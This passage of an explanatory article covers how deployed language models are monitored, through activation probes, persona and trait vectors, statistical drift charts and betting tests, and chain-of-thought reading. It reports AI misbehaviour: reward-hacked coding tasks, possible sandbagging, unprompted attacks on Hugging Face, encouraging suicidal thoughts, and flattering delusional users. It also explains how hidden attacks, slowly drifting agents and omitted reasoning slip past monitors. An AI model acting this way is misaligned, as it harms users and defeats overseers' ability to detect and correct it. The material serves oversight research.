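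Engineers also need a threshold for raising an alarm, which AUC doesn't provide. They choose it according to the false-positive rate they can accept, which is the share of harmless prompts the probe flags. Recall is the share of attacks it catches at that threshold. Among a million prompts with 100 attacks, a probe with 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts. Duan therefore also reports changes in recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Estimating recall at such low rates requires large test sets, but his have at most about 150 harmless examples per task, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false positives.

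Even a high AUC doesn't show that the activation holds more information than the text. A probe that flags requests for malware may simply recognise the topic, which any reader could do. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monitors that had to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the internal states from the original run. Others read the states that the same model produced when it processed a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript, or the same transcript under a new system prompt. The original states gave the best average AUC in every setting, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. These monitors were small add-ons to the model and read the whole conversation, so the figure may not carry over to linear probes. It does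 suggest that the argument for probes rests more on how little compute they need than on access to information missing from the text.

### A direction from two averages

Researchers can compute a trait direction without any training. They collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, average each group, and take the difference between the two averages.

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, two sycophantic answers give (5, 4) and (3, 6), which average (4, 5). Two frank answers give (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

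To follow the trait over time, engineers give each version of the model the same prompts and project its average activation onto d. If this month's version averages (2, 1), its score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. If next month's averages (3, 2.5), its score is 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8. The frank answers average 1.4 on this scale and the sycophantic ones 6.4. Because the prompts haven't changed, the move from near the frank average to almost halfway between the two is model drift.

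### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues turned this subtraction into a largely automatic procedure and named the results persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human preferences, the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts, such as one asking for an evil assistant and one asking for a helpful one, and writes questions that should bring out the difference.

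*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that score too low on either. They filter for the trait because a model told to be evil may still give a kind answer, which would bring the averages for the two kinds of prompt closer together. They average the activations over all the tokens in each remaining answer, then subtract the mean for one kind of prompt from the mean for the other.

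The resulting directions affect behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early vectors to the finished model's activations still strengthened the traits. Post-training seems to adjust how strongly a model expresses these traits more than it creates them.

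For a monitor, the more important test is whether the projection predicts what the model will do. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a modest version of this test, in which system prompts called for a trait at five levels of strength and the persona scores rose roughly in line with the level. This shows that the scores track the instructions, which is easier than predicting whether the model will follow them.

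Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, came closer to a real forecast. Their direction runs from the average of many role-played characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a hermit, to the model's default assistant character. They gave Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, measured where its answer fell on this axis, and then asked something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The model complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles lie about equally far from the assistant. Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, so the score is better at identifying conversations that will stay safe than those that will turn harmful.

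Lu and colleagues also tracked the score turn by turn in simulated conversations with three open models. The score stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, and fell when users discussed emotional problems or the model's own nature. In one conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The same number can also trigger a correction. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest acceptable score, Lu and colleagues replace each activation with

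h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

An activation that scores above τ does not change. If τ is 2 and the activation scores 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 units of v to bring the score up to 2. Applying the formula across several layers cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to track a model during fine-tuning. A later study compared an "evil" vector with a larger set of traits for this purpose.

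### Trait-space monitoring

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice might recommend something dangerous to a bored user. Developers can test for this by questioning every saved version of the model, or checkpoint, but each test requires the model to write dozens of answers and a judge to grade them.

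In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this testing with seven projections, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they combined 30 questions with five system prompts in favour of it and five against, and recorded the activation at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. They subtracted the average activations for the two sets of prompts to get a direction for each trait, and fixed all seven directions before fine-tuning began.

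Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and computed the change along each direction d:

Δs_k = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d

Here h̄_k is the average at checkpoint k and h̄_0 is the average before fine-tuning. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses the seven changes to estimate the share of misaligned answers the model would give. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds 6%.

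They built the monitor on four kinds of fine-tuning data: insecure code, a mostly harmless set with some answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and ordinary school mathematics. They then tested it on three kinds not used to build it: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtle misinformation. The test covered 468 checkpoints across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous by the behavioural measure. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms, and its AUC was 0.989. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous.

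The single "evil" vector missed only eight dangerous checkpoints but raised 64 false alarms, flagging about a quarter of the safe ones. It was sensitive to fine-tuning in general. The extra traits help to separate harmful from harmless change. In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In LLaMA, training on the sensible answers shifted the seven scores 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones did. The full monitor still flagged fewer than 1% of safe checkpoints across the four models, and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

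The reading gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the behavioural threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The reading is useful mostly because it takes fewer resources than the full behavioural test, so developers can take it at every checkpoint and run the full test only when it raises an alarm.

The result also complicates the argument from simplicity, because the seven projections are linear but the random forest that turns them into an alarm is not. When the researchers replaced it with a linear formula, the monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The choice of traits matters, since seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, far more than the chosen seven. But the traits' names can mislead. Honesty alone missed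 just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, so a fall in the honesty score is a good sign that something has gone wrong during fine-tuning, but poor evidence that the model has become dishonest in particular.

### Probes in production

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. The paper's probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model read each prompt.

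Long inputs were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose an attacker hides a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If the request scores 8 per token and the code −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Using the highest-scoring token instead risks false alarms, because among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will probably score high by chance.

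The team's chosen probe computes a weighted average, with learned weights, over every window of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest result. A brief attack can dominate its own window, while one odd token is less likely to set off an alarm. The table compares this probe with other designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt and gives a verdict. The last column covers short attacks that another model disguised as stories.

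| Method | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Learned weights, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (20 separate scorers) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Highest ten-token window (chosen probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
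| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The window probe was trained only on short inputs but missed fewer long attacks than Flash did. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness, and the chosen probe missed more than four in ten of them. Its overall error was only 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash, partly because that measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting makes sense for a product that is very rarely attacked, but it understates the danger if the main worry is determined attackers.

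Pairing the two gives better results than either alone. The pair uses two thresholds:

- at or below τ₁, let the prompt through
- between τ₁ and τ₂, ask the larger model
- at or above τ₂, treat the prompt as an attack

When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the pair's error was lower than that of either method alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that such a pair can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars are wide and overlap. OpenAI also uses probes before larger reviewers when it checks models in training. In both cases the probe selects which conversations get a closer review, so false alarms matter less than they would for a monitor that acts alone. However, the larger model can't catch attacks that the probe confidently lets through, because it never receives them.

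### What nobody thought to label

The main objection is that a probe detects only what someone thought to label. For example, scores for honesty, sycophancy and harmfulness could have stayed flat throughout the episode of stray Russian replies.

Sometimes researchers know which trait they want to measure but can't get examples of it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write any answers as an evil character, which left nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant did work on the original model, so the direction existed even though the standard method couldn't extract it. This is a problem for safety monitoring because the traits that developers train hardest against may be the most difficult to sample.

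Trait-space monitoring has a related weakness when the monitor has few dangerous examples to learn from. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt their monitor without any harmful-advice data, and it missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints that such advice produced. When they also left out the data on extreme sports, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint for three of the four models. The monitors for those three had almost no other dangerous examples to learn from. The monitor for the fourth model, Mistral, had many from insecure code and harmful requests, and it missed 1.9%.

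Mistral's result also supports the best reply to the objection, which is that the examples needn't match the fault exactly. A monitor that has learned from insecure code can recognise the effects of bad financial advice. Adding a trait also takes fairly little work or computing time. The method starts from a description of the trait, and Zeng and colleagues put even an exhaustive test of one trait at around 10 hours on a single graphics processor. Translation tools can suggest which traits to add. Once engineers understood the Russian case, they could have trained a probe to detect a mismatch between the language of a prompt and the user's presumed first language, and run it on every later version of Claude.

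That answers the objection when a new cause produces a known problem, such as when an unfamiliar dataset makes a model harmful in a recognisable way. It is a much weaker answer for new kinds of problem, because someone has to discover them before anyone can label them.

Kaplan (2026), who ran trait-space monitoring alongside behavioural tests, points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the monitoring requires access to a model's internals. Outside evaluators of closed models and businesses that use a model through an API don't have that access, so they have to work from the model's answers.

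## The case for monitoring what the system visibly does

A hospital that uses a model through an API can record the prompts its staff send, the model's answers, and what people do with those answers. Some statisticians think such a record is the right basis for monitoring, even for companies that can look inside their models.

Xie's *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) is a comment on Ji and colleagues' *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). Ji and colleagues argue that statisticians have a large part to play in work on language models, for example in measuring uncertainty and fairness. Xie agrees, and adds that many of these subjects share one structure: a deployed model takes part in a long sequence of interactions, each of which can depend on earlier ones. She concludes that guarantees and alarms should rest on the observable history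 of those interactions, and that internal readings should be optional refinements, useful for tasks such as diagnosing a fault.

Xie argues for monitoring visible behaviour because internal representations are usually specific to one model, and the people who need to monitor a system often can't get at them. A count of wrong answers, by contrast, means the same thing before and after an update, or for a competitor's model. These reasons apply more strongly to the hospital than to Anthropic or Google, which have full access and can compute new directions for every version. Xie's article argues a position and contains no experiments, so the case depends on how well the methods she recommends work in practice.

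### Models that change under one name

Customers have good reason to keep watching, because a model can change while its name stays the same. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Some variation is chance, because models draw their tokens at random, so a change is only meaningful if it exceeds this random variation. Kaplan, whose own behavioural test also checks for this, notes that the same version's answers disagreed with each other 2.8% of the time in one measurement and 7.0% in another.

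*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A grader counted harmful behaviours, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By October, under the same API name, the ratio had reversed.

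A difference in method is unlikely to explain the change between August and October. The August results came from an existing benchmark and Kirgis and colleagues ran the October tests themselves, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same. The name they used, "gpt-5-chat-latest", can also be pointed at a new version by OpenAI at any time. The same study suggests that monitoring a chatbot through its API may not show how it behaves in its app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI presents the two as closely matched.

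Using a dated snapshot of a model does not fully protect against changes in its behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, in 5,400 calls that varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini repeated the test a year later with the same prompts and the same dated snapshot. The pattern of bias had changed significantly, and the premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed its infrastructure, filters or default settings. The 2025 run also didn't log which model answered, so the model can be identified only from the code Facchini ran at the time.

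A year after the 2025 audit, GPT-4.1 was the only one of its four models that Facchini could still access in the same way. Providers had retired two of the others, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. The providers' documented notice periods ranged from zero to six months.

A comparison between two dates can show that something changed, but not when, and by the second date a customer may have relied on the old results for months. To find out sooner, the customer has to measure continually and decide after each measurement whether to raise an alarm.

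### From conversations to a score

Xie records each interaction as

X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)

where P is the prompt with its context, R is the response, and U is any feedback from the user, a tool or the surroundings. In a hospital that uses an AI scribe to draft clinical notes, P might be the transcript of a consultation, R the draft, and U the doctor's edits.

These records aren't independent. A doctor who has seen the scribe drop a drug dose may start to say every dose twice, which changes the next prompt. Xie therefore treats each response as a draw from a distribution Q_t that depends on the current prompt and everything that came before. The subscript t means that Q may change, for example after a model update or a change to the documents the system searches.

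The monitored score is then computed from this record. For example, it could be 1 if the doctor corrected a dose and 0 otherwise. Many such scores are possible, and choosing a good one takes much of the effort.

Xie also wants statements about uncertainty to stay true in use. She distinguishes a model's confidence from a procedure's validity. A model may assign 95% confidence to its answers and be right only 70% of the time. A valid 90% procedure meets its stated guarantee in 90% of cases, however good or bad the model is.

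Conformal prediction does this using past cases. Suppose engineers have measured the model's error on each of 99 questions with known answers. They take the 90th smallest error as a cutoff. The error on a new question then has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff.

The argument works only if the new question is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, a condition that follows from what statisticians call exchangeability. Deployment breaks this condition because users adapt and models change. Xie points to online versions of the method that don't need it. A simple one raises the cutoff by 0.9 units after each miss and lowers it by 0.1 after each success. The two movements balance only when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate settles near 10% even if the questions keep changing. This version requires learning the right answers fairly quickly.

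A monitor can check the same scores for a lasting change. It computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time that statistic exceeds a threshold. After an alarm, Xie would suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them for the system's new behaviour.

### The CUSUM chart

Raising an alarm whenever one day's score is unusually high works well for sudden failures but badly for small, lasting ones, which may never push a single day's score high enough to trigger it. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that accumulates small deviations, now known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

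The derivation starts by putting the scores on a common scale. Subtract the reference average from each score and divide by the reference standard deviation to get z. Suppose z follows a normal curve with mean 0 before the change and mean δ after it, and a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The evidence that one value gives for a change is the logarithm of its probability density after the change, f₁, divided by its density before, f₀:

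ln[f₁(z) / f₀(z)] = δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Values above δ/2 count in favour of a change and values below it count against. If engineers knew the date on which a change might have happened, they would add up the evidence from that date. They don't, so Page's method uses whichever starting date gives the largest total. In practice this means resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, because a stretch of evidence against a change can't be part of the best total. Dividing by δ gives the usual form:

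C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k), with k = δ/2

The alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with −z in place of z, catches falls.

Suppose a company checks a chatbot's answers in batches of 200, and 2% are normally wrong. An average batch has 4 errors, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.98. If the error rate rises to 3%, the average becomes 6, a shift of 2/1.98, or about one standard deviation. The company therefore sets k = 0.5, and it chooses h = 5. With the standard deviation rounded to 2, each batch adds (errors − 4)/2 − 0.5 to the sum:

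| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Sum C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds at batch 8. A rule applied to each batch separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would have needed 10 errors in a batch to raise an alarm, and no batch had that many.

Engineers compare such rules by average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. A good rule has a long average run length when nothing has changed and a short one after a shift. For a two-sided chart with these settings, standard tables give about 465 batches between false alarms and about 10 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. David Siegmund's approximation gives similar figures, 469 and 10.3. CUSUM is better on both measures than the single-batch rule, which would average 370 batches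 between false alarms and 44 to detect the same shift. But the 10 batches CUSUM needs contain 2,000 answers, and about 60 of those are wrong at the new rate.

All of these figures assume a normal curve, which is a rough approximation when the average count is only 4, because error counts can't fall below zero but can run high. Under the normal curve, the chance of a batch exceeding the upper limit of three standard deviations is about 1 in 740, while the true chance of 10 or more errors is about 1 in 134. With exact probabilities, the CUSUM chart raises a false alarm a little more often than once in 400 batches.

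A slightly wrong estimate of the normal error rate does more damage. If the company thinks the rate is 2% but it is really 2.25%, the average time between false alarms falls from 465 batches to about 140. To estimate the rate that precisely, the company would need to check several thousand answers before it started monitoring.

### Testing by betting

Another family of methods avoids the normal curve by treating a monitor as a gambler. The gambler bets against the claim that nothing has changed, and a growing fortune is evidence that the claim is false. With the 2% error rate as the reference, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after every answer:

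new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λr), with r = x − 0.02

Here x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the size of the bet. At λ = 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.99. If 2% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.49 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. If 3% are wrong, the average multiplier is 1.005. Wealth then tends to grow by about 0.22% per answer and reaches 20 after roughly 1,350 answers. (The tendency is lower than the average because a few lucky runs pull the average up.)

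A fair game stays fair whenever the gambler chooses to stop. If the gambler always quits on reaching a wealth of 20, the average final wealth still can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so the gambler can reach 20 at most one time in 20. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so engineers can check the wealth after every answer without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. An ordinary test at the 5% level limits the risk to 5% only for a single look. Someone who repeats it every day until it gives a significant result will eventually get one, even if nothing is wrong.

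Monitoring adds a difficulty, because the gambler doesn't know when the change will come. At λ = 0.5 and a steady 2% error rate, wealth tends to shrink by about 0.19% per answer. After 10,000 normal answers it would typically be less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value, and the gambler would take far too long to recover once the errors began. The remedy is to send in a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every step and add up what they all hold:

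M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λr_t)

If nothing changes, the gamblers' total can't on average exceed the money they brought, which is 1 per answer. Raising the alarm when the total reaches M = 10,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 10,000 answers between false alarms. This holds even if the data aren't normally distributed, as long as the reference rate is right. Tracking the richest gambler instead of the total gives a version of CUSUM.

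Engineers may not want an alarm for every small change in a model's behaviour. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) therefore built a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance. It detected changes in toxicity and translation performance using hundreds of prompts.

### Learning what to bet on

So far the gambler has bet on the error rate, a measure someone chose in advance. Critics of probes could therefore make the same complaint here, that a monitor detects only what someone thought to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by letting the gambler choose a new bet at every step, based on all the observations so far, as long as it bets before the next one arrives.

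Each bet is a function f that should give higher values after the change than before. The return is its value on the new observation minus its average over a calibration set of observations from before the change:

r_t = f_t(X_t) − average of f_t over the calibration set

To choose f, the program picks a point where the data might have changed and trains a small classifier to tell observations before it from those after it. The classifier's output becomes the next bet. If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only noise, and its bets should win nothing on new data. The guarantee on false alarms strictly holds only as the calibration set grows very large, but in simulations 30 observations were enough. With only 10, false alarms came too early when the target was an average of 10,000 steps before a false alarm.

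Zhou and colleagues built several versions. One applies the classifier to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text or picture. Another has a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose yes/no questions about the data and uses the answers. A third combines the two. On three datasets, the researchers compared these versions with monitors whose measure stays fixed.

In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with yes/no questions detected the change fastest, and the question it learned was whether the review mentions the restaurant's ambiance or atmosphere. A fixed monitor given a description of the right topic in advance was surprisingly slow, apparently because a sentence about ambiance makes a poor direction in embedding space. In one test on bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%,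 and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The combined version was fastest in both.

The third dataset came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, who used an AI scribe to draft their notes. The vendor updated the scribe's model in February 2026 without saying what had changed. Zhou and colleagues compared the drafts with the doctors' final notes from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change sooner than the fixed ones. The embedding and combined versions were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. But the hospital's AI team found the yes/no questions more useful because they showed what had changed. In one run, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%. Doctors also reported less unnecessary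 material in the drafts.

This is a good result for monitoring without internal access, because nobody had told the program to look for redundant text. But the changes were large, and a rise from 52% to 88% is much easier to find than a rise from 2% to 3%. The hospital also already knew the date of its update. The program analyses edits, which depend on the doctors as well as the scribe, so if busy doctors stopped correcting drafts, redundant text would seem to disappear from the record in the same way. And if the provider of the language model that answers the yes/no questions replaced it without notice, the monitor could raise an alarm even though the scribe hadn't changed.

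### Alarms when correct answers are scarce

Experts can check only a few of a deployed model's answers. Another language model can judge the rest quickly but makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on unchecked answers + (true rate on checked answers − judge's rate on those same answers)

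Suppose the judge marks 10% of the unchecked answers as wrong. On the answers that experts have also checked, it marks 8% as wrong and the experts mark 12%. The judge is too lenient by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 14%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias, even if the judge is poor. The correction varies less when the judge's marks closely follow the experts'. The method can also adjust how much weight it gives the judge, based on how well the judge has recently agreed with the experts.

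The monitor compares the average error rate since deployment with the rate before deployment. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the rate since deployment exceeds a cautious high estimate of the earlier rate by more than a set tolerance. At each step in the experiments, the monitor received one item with a correct label and 15 without.

| Task | Limit crossed | Alarm with judge and labels | Alarm with labels only |
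|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising increasingly noisy images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Answering questions that became harder | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The judge shortened the delay by a fifth in the image task and by about an eighth in question answering. A third method, which used no correct labels, never raised an alarm in the image task. Better judges shortened the delay more. With the weight adjusted automatically, the average alarm for question answering came at step 509 with a small Qwen model as judge and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

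These delays are long even though the researchers allowed a chance of a false alarm as high as 25% over the whole run. This is partly because the monitor tracks an average since deployment, so old successes dilute new faults. If the error rate is 2% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 3%, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect persistent decline, so a company worried about sudden failures would also need another method.

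In the question-answering task the model never changed, and only the questions did, so the rise in errors came entirely from input drift.

### Baselines that move

Input drift also complicates the choice of reference period. If a tax chatbot's reference period is August, April's questions will look like a fault every year. The natural remedy is an adaptive baseline, which recomputes the normal average and spread from recent data.

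Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested charts with fixed and moving limits in a simulation. Five agents built on GPT-4o mini held different pieces of information and learned from each other by asking questions. The right answers to some questions changed over time, so healthy agents had to keep changing too. Helm and colleagues summarised the whole group's answers in one number per step. The chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned when its limits came from a fixed reference period, but few when they came from the latest 200 steps.

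The researchers then made one agent start giving useless answers. The adaptive chart caught the change when it was abrupt but mostly missed it when it was gradual, because the chart's limits moved with the group's behaviour. The gradual change still reduced the other agents' accuracy.

An adaptive chart can detect a lasting shift only while its window still contains data from before the shift. Once the new behaviour fills the window, an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had changed. In the chatbot example, suppose the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month and the baseline is always the previous month. For batches of 200, each monthly rise is about a tenth of a standard deviation, well below the 0.5 standard deviations that the CUSUM chart subtracts from every batch. After 20 months the error rate has doubled to 4%, and the chart has probably raised no more than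 the usual false alarms.

CUSUM accumulates evidence over time, but it has the same problem because the fault lies in the reference it compares behaviour against. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a group of bad agents can move the system by a limited but real amount while keeping the chance of an alarm as close as they like to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all honest learning and catch every slow attacker. They expect monitors that read activations to face the same trade-off, so the problem is not a reason to monitor the system's internals instead.

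A company can reduce this trade-off by using an adaptive baseline for live traffic and a fixed one for a set of test prompts that it sends the model every week. An approved update can still change the answers to those prompts, and a person then has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour as the baseline.

### A steady score during a failure

A well-designed chart can also track the wrong measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures during which every measurement in use looks normal. In one case from another researcher's work, a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluations while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

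Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent in this sense. One researcher selected these incidents from those that became public, so the figure doesn't show how common silent failures are. Bajaj says that in many of the cases, monitoring the available data could have revealed the fault. A second chart that tracked variety could have caught the collapse without access to the model's activations, though it would have raised some extra false alarms.

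## The case for keeping the model's reasoning in readable text

Some faults can't be detected from a model's behaviour alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that does badly on a safety test. Monitoring its actions can't show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to. Its chain of thought sometimes can, because models often write down what they intend to do. The chain of thought is also already in words, so reading it takes no probe or verbaliser.

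Reading a model's chain of thought can make its cheating much easier to catch. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model that sometimes cheated at coding tasks by making them look finished. The researchers caught about 60% of its most common tricks from the code alone, and 95% when they also read the chain of thought.

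Written reasoning also helps investigators after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that helped investigate, examined roughly 1,300 raw chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who also worked on the investigation, wrote that the investigation relied heavily on these chains of thought.

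Proponents think developers should preserve readable reasoning while they have it, rather than count on decoding whatever replaces it. The best-known statement of this view is a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Greenblatt, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki all signed it. A year later, these three argued in public over whether OpenAI was putting readable reasoning at risk.

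### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The argument starts from how information moves through a transformer. Each layer passes its results to the next, and attention never carries a late layer's results back to an early one. Those results can reach the early layers only through a token the model writes, which the model then processes from the first layer up.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and suppose one layer can do one step. A model with four layers gets through four steps before it has to write something, however long its prompt is. It needs 25 passes to finish, so it writes at least 24 tokens on the way to its answer. For N steps and a depth of D layers,

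minimum written tokens = N/D (rounded up) − 1

Recurrent depth raises D without adding layers. A four-layer model can reach a depth of 8 by looping, which lowers the minimum to 12 tokens. At a depth of 100, the model could do the whole task without writing any tokens.

Korbak and colleagues also claim that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long chains of reasoning. They add that models tend to use words in their ordinary senses because they learn to write from human text. If both claims are true, a model planning something very harmful would have to do some of its planning in text that people can read.

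A model can still leave out the incriminating part of its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, compares the model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. Some harmful acts also take very little reasoning, and they may become more common as people trust AI with higher-stakes work. In those cases, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, which Korbak and colleagues consider useful but not robust.

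### What developers would have to do

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well a monitor can read each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them in decisions about training and release. If a model's reasoning became harder to read late in training, the company might go back to an earlier checkpoint. A company that chose an architecture with unreadable reasoning would record why.

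*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measurement that is fairly easy to run: a language model scores chains of thought for legibility and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer appears in the text). *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also calls for tests of what models can do with no chain of thought at all. These tests matter because even a perfectly readable chain offers little assurance if the model could cause a catastrophe without one.

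Developers also need to be careful about how they train, because training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from this kind of training pressure. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users who see it could report problems, but companies might then feel pressure to make it look safe.

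### The dispute over Astra

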